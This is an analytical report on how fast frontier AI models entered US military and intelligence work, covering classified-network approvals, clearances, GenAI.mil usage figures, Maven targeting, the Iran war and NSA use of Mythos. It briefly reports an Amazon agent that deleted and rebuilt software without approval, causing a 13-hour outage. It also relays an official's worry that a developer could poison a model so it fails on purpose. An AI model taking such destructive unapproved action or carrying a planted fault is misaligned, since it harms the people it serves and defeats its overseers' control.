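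On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) to put their technology on IL6 and IL7 networks. It added Oracle the same day. Newer AI vendors said the military had cut the time to bring them onto secret and top-secret systems to less than three months, according to a Reuters story published by KSL as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. The process had previously taken 18 months or longer.

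There are reasons to be cautious about the reported fall from 18 months to three. The vendors did not say when their measurements start and end, and a company with a new Pentagon deal has little reason to complain about delays. The 18-month baseline is close to Kane and Chaudhry's range for a single authorization to operate, but it fits some earlier cases poorly. Claude, for example, reached IL6 through Palantir less than five months after its release in 2024. Some of the apparent improvement may come from comparing companies that had to build a classified system from scratch with companies that moved into an existing one built by someone else.

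The agreements gave no start dates. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had contracts while others were still finalising the details. DefenseScoop (2026) could not establish whether all eight companies already had full authorization for classified networks or some were still on a faster path towards it. Several of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud hosting, so there were fewer new frontier models than companies.

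Better evidence came on September 10, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude and that the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. He added that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. OpenAI reached its classified deal at the end of February. If ChatGPT was part of the Maven move, and "months ago" means at least two, it reached Maven within about four and a half months of the deal. That is consistent with the vendors' three months but doesn't prove it. Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so his praise for the replacements deserves less weight than the dates.

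ChatGPT therefore seems to have reached Maven's classified users before it reached the ordinary staff on GenAI.mil. Maven was already running, and commanders needed a replacement for a model they were about to lose.

Most other people with clearances were still waiting. In an interview quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said around the time of the May agreements that the department wanted to extend GenAI.mil itself to IL6 and IL7. On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said the department was still "going to proliferate" frontier models to SIPR (its secret network), JWICS (the top-secret one) and special access programs, which only people on a specific list may enter (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). So in late September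 2026 the military had at least two labs' models in use in Maven, but no general chatbot on its classified networks to match the unclassified one.

### Computing power behind the fence

Every classified network needs its own chips. A commercial cloud company can move spare capacity between customers within seconds, but when demand jumps, a secret network can't use chips connected to the internet, and a top-secret network can't use chips on a secret one.

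Holding a copy of a model is easier than providing enough servers for everyone who uses it. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, so the model fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least eight chips, which fit in a single server. Labs don't publish the size of their best models, so the true number could be several times higher. Three labs' models on a secret network, a top-secret network and one special access program would need nine separate installations. Each would need enough additional servers for its own busiest hour, even if the others were idle at the time.

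Demand per user is also rising. Husain told the June conference that the models "consume a ton of tokens" (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word) and that the most valuable tasks need more of them. An agent working through a long task may read and write far more text than a chatbot answering one question, so a network with enough chips for a chatbot may have far too few for agents.

Stanley, the AI chief, told a conference in September, "We don't have the capacity." Stanley said that the whole industry had the same problem, and that the department would have to choose models of the right size for each task. This would save computing power, but some users will get a weaker model than the lab's best, however quickly the approvals go through. A chip shortage can therefore deprive the government of part of a lab's lead even if the conversion lag stays the same.

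The May agreements partly address this. The Pentagon said the eight companies would provide the resources to deploy on both IL6 and IL7, and the presence of Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia suggests it was buying places to run models as well as the models. Michael also said the department wanted open models alongside the labs' proprietary ones. With an open model, the department can hold the weights itself and install them on as many networks as it has chips for, without asking a lab to trust each new site. The best open models are some months behind the leading proprietary ones, which offsets part of the time saved on installation.

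### People who can go inside

Anyone who installs or repairs a model on a classified network, or views its output there, normally needs a security clearance. In early 2025, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of the background investigations, took about eight months on average to complete a top-secret case. Secret clearances were quicker, and the government can grant an interim clearance while an investigation continues.

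An eight-month clearance process takes longer than the three months that the vendors described. A lab that joined a top-secret network that quickly must have relied on people who already had clearances or received interim ones, or on a partner's cleared staff. Hiring former soldiers, intelligence officers and contractors is a common way to get cleared people quickly, but few of these people have built a frontier model.

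The company itself needs a clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it and show that it needs access for a particular piece of work. The government then checks who owns and controls the company, which can take time if the company has raised money from foreign funds. Its key managers must also get personal clearances, so the company's clearance can take at least as long as the slowest of theirs. Cleared engineers also have to work in an approved secure room rather than an ordinary lab office.

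A new lab can avoid much of this by working through a company such as Palantir or Microsoft, which already has the clearances and secure rooms. The lab then needs only a small cleared team, but it depends on its partner for everything that happens on the network.

Many researchers at US frontier labs are not American citizens, which is a harder problem because only citizens can hold a full clearance. In rare cases, the government gives a non-citizen limited access to information up to the secret level. If the person who best understands a fault is Canadian, for example, a cleared colleague has to reproduce the fault outside the classified network with unclassified data, ask for help, and bring the fix back in.

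One workaround was to have foreign engineers give instructions while a cleared American typed the commands. This saved time by letting people without clearances do most of the technical work, which was also the security objection to it. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain Pentagon cloud systems this way, although their American escorts often lacked the skill to judge the commands they were asked to enter. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the work after press reports exposed the practice in July 2025.

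Clearances also don't cover most of the people who made the model. In March 2026, Michael worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military on purpose or made things up. A developer could do this during training, before the weights reach a classified network, and vetting the few engineers who install them would not catch it. Vetting everyone with access to training would address the concern, but it would add hundreds of researchers, many of them foreign, to a clearance process that already takes months per person.

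Gekker and colleagues include vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among their priorities, but it isn't in their top ten for either importance or cost-effectiveness. Better sharing of threat information is in the top ten for both. Their experts were ranking ways to make AI more secure, so an agency that wants to use a model sooner might well rank clearances higher.

For now, labs send a small number of cleared engineers to work with the government. OpenAI said its February 2026 agreement would put such engineers alongside government staff, with cleared safety researchers also involved. These cleared staff can see how the model fails on real classified tasks, which their colleagues at the lab cannot. But they can't send the failed examples back to the lab for training the next version unless the government first declassifies the examples or removes the secrets from them.

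## Why does access not at once change how officials work?

On 19 May 2026, Google released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to both the public and the Pentagon. In CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), Joshua Marcuse, director of defence strategy at Google's government business, called the same-day release unprecedented. So for unclassified work, a lab that is already on GenAI.mil can sometimes give Pentagon staff a new model as soon as the public gets it. But staff still have to change how they work, and the Pentagon's figures suggest that only a minority have made AI part of their daily routine.

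### How many people use GenAI.mil?

Two Pentagon officials give the same starting figure of about 80,000 generative AI users but date it differently. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary, dates it to the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025, when staff relied on "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere, Harper reported. Emil Michael, the technology chief, dates it to December 2025, just before the GenAI.mil portal opened, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). If Mazol is right, some of the later growth may have come before GenAI.mil existed.

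The portal gained users quickly. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports more than a million after about two months, and its *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports 1.2 million by late April. In May the War Department reported over 1.3 million.

On 12 June, Michael said that 1.5 million of 3.5 million people were "using AI every day". Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. But official releases before and after that date say only that people "have used" GenAI.mil. One of these, from the Department of War in June, put the number at over 1.6 million. The 1.5 million figure falls between the totals in those releases, so it almost certainly counts everyone who had ever tried the portal.

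The number of prompts also makes 1.5 million daily users implausible. Staff had sent about 57 million prompts by 22 May, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 per user since the launch, or roughly 350,000 a day across the department. If each daily user sent five prompts, the portal had about 70,000 users on an average day. Use was growing, so the number in May was probably higher, but not the roughly twenty times higher needed to reach 1.5 million.

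In September, Mazol separated the two measures, saying that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher count in its title, which came from the department's top AI officer. The two officials' totals conflict, because a portal can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol's total was probably out of date, since Kelley had already reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July, before the portal added ChatGPT and Grok. The officials may also have counted different things, such as people and accounts.

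| Date in 2026 | Count | Description at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Over 1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| May | Over 1.3 million | "Have used" it | War Department |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | "Using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | Over 1.6 million | "Have used" it | Department of War |
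| 13 August | 1.7 million | "Active users" | CNAS |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | "Have used" it | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | Use AI nearly every day | Harper |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

The 1,775% rise that Rogelberg reported in June is exactly the growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million people, so it measures how many had tried the portal. The percentage of staff depends on whom officials count. The same 1.7 million is 57% of Mazol's three million personnel, 49% of Michael's 3.5 million and, according to Marcuse, 42% of the "total defense population".

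The number of people who use a tool at all has grown much faster than the amount of their work that depends on it. If the conversion lag ends with regular use, the best available measure is the number of heavy users, which was half a million, or about one in six of the department's personnel, nine months after launch. The share will never reach 100%, because many staff, such as mechanics, don't sit at a computer, as Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, pointed out in April. He cared more about efficiency than about user numbers, but said there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for it, just as there weren't when offices gave up typewriters.

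### Agents that can't send an email

The official who got as much done in 20 minutes at home as in four hours at work complained in September that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents, though staff had been building them there since March. GovConWire reported that they made about 8,000 in the first 48 hours and 20,000 in two weeks. By mid-April they had made over 103,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

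Both accounts can be true because "agent" means something different in each. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Pentagon's personnel recovery agency, tested the portal's agent builder for DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. Users write instructions, upload reference documents and set prompts, then chat with the result. Schaeffer made an agent that writes a news brief every morning, but it couldn't email the brief to anyone, even Schaeffer. It could read public sources and uploaded files, but not the office's email or SharePoint, the Microsoft system where many offices keep their documents. This is close to a chatbot with saved instructions. The September official presumably wanted software that could carry out a task using several other programs.

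Schaeffer also wrote that GenAI.mil had recently released an API, but the official said months later that there was none. Schaeffer found that connections often failed, so the official may have given up on the API or may never have had access.

Suppose a supply clerk gets 60 emails a day asking for spare parts. With a working API, a program can pass each email to the model, look up the part in the stock database and leave a draft reply for the clerk to check. Without one, the clerk has to copy the email into the portal, look up the part by hand, paste in the details and copy the answer back out. For a short email, this takes longer than writing the reply without the model, so a sensible clerk won't use it.

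Long, one-off documents are different, because a few minutes of copying can save hours of drafting. This probably explains why officials' success stories are mostly about documents. Michael's examples were a job description and a report to Congress that used to take 200 staff hours and now takes five. Popular agents draft reports on lessons learned and estimates of what an operation requires. But the portal limits even this work. When Schaeffer tried it, it couldn't turn a PDF of survey results into a spreadsheet file or draw on earlier conversations.

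Most of the 103,000 agents probably get little use. Breaking Defense reported 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is about 11 sessions per agent, or fewer than two a week. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, so many of the others may have been tried only once or twice, by the person who built them. The number of agents is also unclear. The War Department wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in May, but Marcuse still gave 100,000 in August.

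### Nobody knows where the data is

Better software would fix only some of these problems. An agent with access to every file server still needs someone to tell it which one holds the right records. Colonel Richard Becker of the Army's intelligence command said at an event that the department doesn't have a good grasp of where its data is, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*. The department had been ordered to catalogue that data years earlier, in 2021. At the same event, the Army's chief data officer, David Markowitz, said that speed depends less on having the best algorithm than on how easily a unit can fit an agent into its workflow. If so, a few months' difference between two labs' models may matter less to most units than a year's difference in the state of their records.

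Steckler gives two examples of problems with military data. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army program meant to supply other programs with trustworthy AI, said the data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce.

These problems affect some kinds of AI more than others. Labels, such as a note of which vehicle appears in a photograph, matter most for training image-recognition software. A frontier model can usually make sense of an unlabelled maintenance log, so messy records should matter less as models improve. But even a better model can't read a log that the ship's crew never kept, or one on a network it can't reach.

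Becker also blames the networks. Policy requires separate networks for different classifications and partners, and Becker would put all the data on one, as banks do. That would make the data much easier for AI agents to use, but separate networks limit how much a single spy or break-in can expose. In early 2026 the Army took a more modest step, setting up a data operations centre that finds authoritative data for divisions that want to build applications.

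### Too few tests on the actual job

Security approval doesn't test whether a system's answers are good enough for a particular job, but officials sometimes treat it as if it did. When one official described the safeguards on GenAI.mil's agents to Breaking Defense, the main evidence he or she cited was the agents' IL5 authorization.

An AI system that works well elsewhere can fail in military conditions. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models perform about 30% worse on the small computers that drones carry than in the lab. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Expensive American technology struggled early in the war in Ukraine, and the firms that later succeeded did so by developing and testing their systems on the battlefield, which made testing part of getting them into use.

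Office software needs the same kind of test by people who know the work. The Defense Health Agency had 200 healthcare providers try to break its AI systems, looking for confusing language and ethical risks. That is a large commitment for people who also have patients, and the department couldn't do anything similar for 103,000 agents, so the only person who tests an agent is probably, in most cases, the person who built it. This is acceptable for agents on the portal that write a morning news brief, but less so for those that analyse images and write reports on what they show.

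### Fewer people, and little training

By Steckler's count, the Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025. The remaining staff have to take on more duties while rebuilding the knowledge their colleagues took with them, which makes it hard to find time to redesign how their offices work.

The cuts also push people towards AI. Glassman said the department had lost "some really, really good people" and that the remaining staff were under pressure to use the tools. One depleted team owed Congress a report, and Glassman told it to do its best with GenAI.mil. A week later the team said the result was its best in five years. This is encouraging, but the team was judging its own work, and an experienced colleague who might have spotted a plausible mistake may have left.

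Training hasn't kept up with access. On launch day, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on staff computers, and people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether someone had hacked them, DefenseScoop reported. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list. When the model changes, people also have to relearn some habits, which takes far longer than swapping the software, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The Pentagon's AI office has created a task force to work on this. It has started streamlining workflows with units including the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. This takes longer than switching on a portal, but it aims for deeper use.

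### Careers and favourite equipment

Steckler's main example of cultural resistance comes from Army aviation, where Steckler served. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The commander of the aviation brigade involved said the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. But when the Army began its own pairing program in 2014, it chose the Shadow, a drone it already knew, and used it mainly to scout for helicopter pilots. It might instead have explored what drones could do that helicopters couldn't. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre warned that buying too many unmanned aircraft would "start taking away from manned platforms". The Royal Navy's battleship officers had made much the same mistake with the aircraft carrier.

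The Shadow became obsolete, and some units left theirs at home when they deployed. Yet the Army kept the program going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who go along with a program and report success, and that gives junior leaders few ways to say it isn't working. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

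The same incentives can discourage people from trying AI. An officer who submits a staff estimate containing a figure the AI invented has to explain the error, but spending three days writing the estimate without AI is treated as normal work. Steckler doubts that commanders will accept the failures that come with experiments while promotions reward avoiding failure.

Incentives can also inflate the usage figures. Glassman said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Some of the two million weekly users may have logged in mainly because a superior wanted them to, much as units kept reporting success with the Shadow.

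A drone program is an imperfect guide to a chatbot, though, because a chatbot is easy to stop using and doesn't take pilots out of the cockpit. Culture is therefore more likely to slow the last stage, when offices reorganise their work, than to slow regular use. So far, the popular agents mostly speed up paperwork that the military already required, and there is little sign that offices are asking whether they still need it.

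Officials' loyalty to familiar ways of buying can also cancel the time saved by a shortcut. The Replicator program, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. To save time, its leaders took the money from the armed services' existing budgets. The services then insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their representatives chose the aircraft. The program had delivered only hundreds of drones by the deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Two offices then managed the purchase, one for the aircraft and one for the munition. GenAI.mil, by contrast, went from order to launch in 54 days, Marcuse writes. It had a central owner in the Pentagon's AI office, and no service had to give up a weapon to make room for it.

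### Civilian agencies have a similar gap

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the public inventories in which civilian agencies report their AI projects. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than the year before. But of the uses with a stated stage of deployment, nearly 60% were still in pilot or earlier. Five large agencies accounted for over half the total, while the average small agency listed only five uses. Agencies compile the inventories themselves, and clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the growth.

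Many of the causes are familiar from the Pentagon. Technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot said it helped when a supervisor explicitly let them experiment. Agencies also lost at least some technical staff in the 2025 cuts. Many AI specialists were recent hires, who are easier to dismiss during probation, but it is unclear how many left for that reason. Brookings adds that tying AI to job cuts may make staff more reluctant to adopt it.

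Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, against 41% in the private sector. But more private-sector employees used it daily or several times a week, 25% against 21%. The public figures cover state as well as federal workers, and the private sector has fewer office jobs, so a government office may lag further behind a comparable company than the survey shows.

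By this standard the Pentagon looks fairly ordinary. Its half million heavy users make up about 17% of its personnel, though this count uses a somewhat stricter definition than the survey did and came about nine months later. Marcuse argues that the Pentagon now leads most large companies in putting AI to work. It plausibly leads in how quickly it gave people access, but the figures don't show that its people use AI more deeply. Google is also one of the portal's suppliers.

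Managers seem to strongly affect how often officials use AI. In public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with strongly supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37% where support was low. Part of the gap may exist because managers are more likely to encourage AI where it is obviously useful. Gallup also finds that many people who have AI at work don't use it because they can't see how it applies to their job. Some of them may be right, such as a clerk whose model can't reach the stock database.

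### When resistance is sound

Andrew Mapes, the AI office's acting second-in-command, argues that the military can't take five to ten years to adopt something new while the technology speeds up. This is a strong argument against making every office repeat the same review, but a much weaker one against checking what a model produces. If some of the 200 hours that staff used to spend on a report to Congress went to checking figures, then some of the 195 hours saved had been spent on quality control.

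The missing connections also provide some protection. According to Breaking Defense, an Amazon agent reportedly chose to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting again. It didn't need anyone's approval, and the deletion caused a 13-hour outage. The agents Schaeffer described couldn't do this because they lacked the necessary connections, which is also why they couldn't send an email. Each new connection makes an agent more useful and its mistakes more damaging, so it makes sense to test before opening one.

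Agencies have been too lax in some areas. They must report details of testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, where AI is the main basis for a decision about, for example, someone's benefits. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already running in 2025. The agencies may have run the tests without reporting them, but a person who has lost a benefit can't tell whether they did.

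The soldiers who left their Shadows at home were also resisting an official program, and they were right. Low use can mean that staff are stuck in their ways or that the tool is bad, and a commander who only counts logins can't tell which. Steckler wants feedback channels that reward people for being candid, and would modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them, because trust will determine how widely the military uses AI. A proper test may delay an agent by a month, but if a unit discovers during an operation a fault that the test would have caught, it may stop using the agent for much longer than that.

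## What have frontier models changed in military and intelligence work so far?

Apart from paperwork on GenAI.mil, frontier models have most clearly changed how the US military chooses what to strike. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir software for this work, had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Maven also provides the longest public record of a government using commercial AI. It began in 2017 with image recognition, a much older kind of AI than today's chatbots, and did not gain a frontier model until more than seven years later.

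### Five years before the breakthrough

Project Maven started because the military filmed far more drone footage than it could watch. Seven-person teams working seven days a week got through about 15% of their footage, and the military threw the rest away, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The Pentagon approved the project in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

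The team got its first algorithms to special operators in Somalia by the end of that year, but the operators soon disconnected them. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they did so because the software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered and distracted the analysts. It also labelled almost everything and fitted badly with older systems. Maven then sent someone who knew how to screen drone footage to work alongside the analysts. They tested, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which could hide a weapon. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage, according to Kraus.

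Maven reached over 60 sites in 2018. Google, which supplied some of the algorithms, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. The Marine colonel in charge, Drew Cukor, turned to Palantir for a single map display that would combine all the data. The display became the Maven Smart System, which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing for targeting in 2020.

The breakthrough came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Manson said the algorithms at first worked poorly with snow and tanks, so the team collected new images and had companies retrain the software overnight. By May the corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, sometimes 70 in a day and once 267.

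Regular use in a war came about five years after approval. Conversion lag doesn't account for all of that time, because in 2017 nobody had a model that could reliably find a Russian tank in the snow. But much of the work was joining up data feeds, fitting the software into old systems and winning over sceptical units.

Maven then spread quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). In September 2024 Palantir announced an expansion to all the armed services. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling by $795 million because it expected much more demand, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. By March 2026 every combatant command used the system, and a Pentagon memo gave it stable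 funding as a formal program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

MeriTalk reported over 20,000 active users in May 2025, four times the number in March 2024 and more than double the number in January 2025. The figures in the first two rows below are calculated from those multiples.

| Date | Maven users | Source |
|---|---|---|
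| March 2024 | About 5,000 | MeriTalk |
| January 2025 | Under 10,000 or so | MeriTalk |
| May 2025 | Over 20,000 | MeriTalk |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Harper |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Harper |

The number of users grew fastest in early 2025, soon after Palantir and Anthropic announced that they were bringing Claude to classified networks. Claude may have attracted some of the new users, but the expansion to all the military services at about the same time may have too. Mazol links the latest doubling to the Iran war, but the number of users grew by a slightly larger percentage in the eight months before January 2026 than in the eight months after. The earlier and later figures also come from different offices, which may count users differently.

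Some units also seem to rely heavily on Maven. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). If he is right, these units have already reorganised their work around it. The system is still spreading. The Marine Corps widened access to accounts from 1 October 2026 (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). NATO bought its own version in 2025, and Poland has now signed a contract (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

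### What Claude added

In Maven, image recognition finds a possible target in a satellite or drone picture and puts a box around it. Other software compares distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit it. Manson told Bateman that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find the targets. An officer can ask a question in plain English instead of searching several databases. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* adds that the models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. They also help with the slow paperwork of deciding which intelligence the US may share with allies.

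The best-known figures for the effect come from an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery and took over part of Maven in 2023. Steckler reports that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with image recognition and 5,000 once Claude was added. CSIS gives the same tenfold and fivefold gains and traces them to an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book. The two reports don't confirm each other, because both appear to rest on this one official, whose agency helped run the program.

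Neither Steckler nor CSIS defines "processed", but it can't mean "struck", because even in the Iran war the US hit about 340 targets a day on average. A better guide is a goal that NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described in May 2025. He said the Army wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets" (Breaking Defense, 2025). On that reading, a processed target is a candidate that staff have either chosen or dismissed, and many are dismissed.

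The amount of attention each candidate gets also matters. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts handle 5,000 candidates in a day, each candidate gets just under three minutes of one person's time. That may be enough to reject a tractor that the software has labelled as a tank, but it's very little time to check whether a building is still used for the purpose listed in an old file. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

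The military could add Claude to Maven fairly quickly because the slow work was already done. By 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven, so engineers didn't have to find and connect the data first. Thousands of people already used the map display every day, and Palantir's classified environment already had its approvals. It's unclear when Maven's users began relying on Claude. They were using it in the Iran war, about 16 months after the November 2024 announcement, whereas image recognition had taken five years to get that far.

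In *I helped build the Pentagon's AI transformation*, Cukor (2026) credits Maven's success to senior leaders who fought for it and to dismantling old workflows instead of adding AI to them. Cukor now runs a firm that advises companies on such changes, so he has a reason to stress reorganisation over technology. But his account fits what happened with Claude. Stanley said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Adding a language model to that arrangement would have sped up some of the reading but not the copying.

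### The Iran war and the Venezuela raid

Central Command said it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in early 2026. The total passed 13,000 in the first 38 days. Manson reports that Maven supported the campaign with image recognition and Claude. Central Command has not named Maven, but said that AI sometimes does in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

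CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The first day of a planned campaign is a poor test of Maven's effect, because staff can prepare a list of fixed targets long beforehand. Manson also cautions that the total isn't necessarily the result of AI. AI should matter more for targets that move, because a process that takes three hours can't catch a missile launcher that drives off after half an hour. Whitworth says that in one exercise Maven helped a targeting cell cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes.

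Much less is known about AI's role in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Steckler writes that Claude reportedly played a role, but it is unclear what that was. CSIS says the military used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system, while Kraus says Maven's software reportedly supported the raid. Capturing one man doesn't require thousands of targets a day, so Claude may well have done something quite different, such as summarising reports. These accounts are decent evidence that people running operations had Claude by then, but almost no evidence of how much it helped.

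### Did faster targeting help win?

Steckler argues that the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting, and compares the target count to the tallies of sorties and bombs in Vietnam. The slowing pace of the strikes gives this some support. By Manson's count, the US had hit about 6,000 targets after ten days. That leaves roughly 7,000 for the next 28 days, or 250 a day, a quarter of the first day's total. If Maven could really process 5,000 candidate targets a day, target processing probably didn't limit the campaign for most of the war. The limit may have been munitions, aircraft or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

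Stanley, who called Maven's results "magic on the battlefield", said in September that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains, which it would need to do for a war lasting months. Eleven days earlier, Edwards (2026) had reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Both can be true if planners can use Maven to see a unit's stocks but not yet to trace a missile part back to the factory.

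Faster processing also doesn't correct outdated records, and it leaves less time for someone to notice them. On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school in southern Iran and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence, according to an NPR introduction from March reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. The Pentagon was then still investigating whether Maven had played any part.

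The government did put a frontier model into regular use in a war. The strategic result was poor, but that can happen when leaders choose aims that no number of air strikes will achieve. Ukraine may be better evidence of the military value of speed. There the US combined targets from Maven with HIMARS rocket launchers and an army that could sometimes act on a location within seconds, but it's hard to separate Maven's contribution from that of the rockets.

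### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA got a frontier model into use with far less preparation. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing federal use of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because it was so good at hacking. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using it, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off. About 40 organisations had access. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access too, through the UK's AI Security Institute.

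The first reported uses were defensive. The NSA tried Mythos on Microsoft software and liked how quickly it found flaws, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency was also using it for offensive operations. Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). It's unclear whether they take part in live operations or only adapt the model. Two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but did not say it had been used for this.

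Intelligence agencies also tested Mythos on the government's own classified systems. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, said the model "broke into almost all" of them within hours. An unnamed official gave a more cautious account in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, saying that the model found some flaws within hours but that this doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The official's version is safer because Warner was relaying what someone else had told him. In either account, agencies were using a restricted model for serious work on secret systems within about two months of the first reports that they had it.

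The NSA's advantage from this depends on what others can get. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking it to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But many said they regularly used other models for security work, including open ones that a foreign agency could also download.

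### Small agencies or small teams?

The NSA's speed might suggest that technical agencies can put AI models to use faster than large military forces can. Part of the reason is that a specialist can test whether a suspected software flaw is real, often on a copy of the program, and one good flaw may be enough to get into a network. None of this requires retraining a division or rewriting its doctrine.

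The NSA is large, but only a small group within it had to change how it worked, and the same can happen inside an army. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell used Maven to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller saving in staff would be large. A small team isn't enough on its own, though. The operators in Somalia were also a small team, and they unplugged Maven until someone came to help them make it useful.

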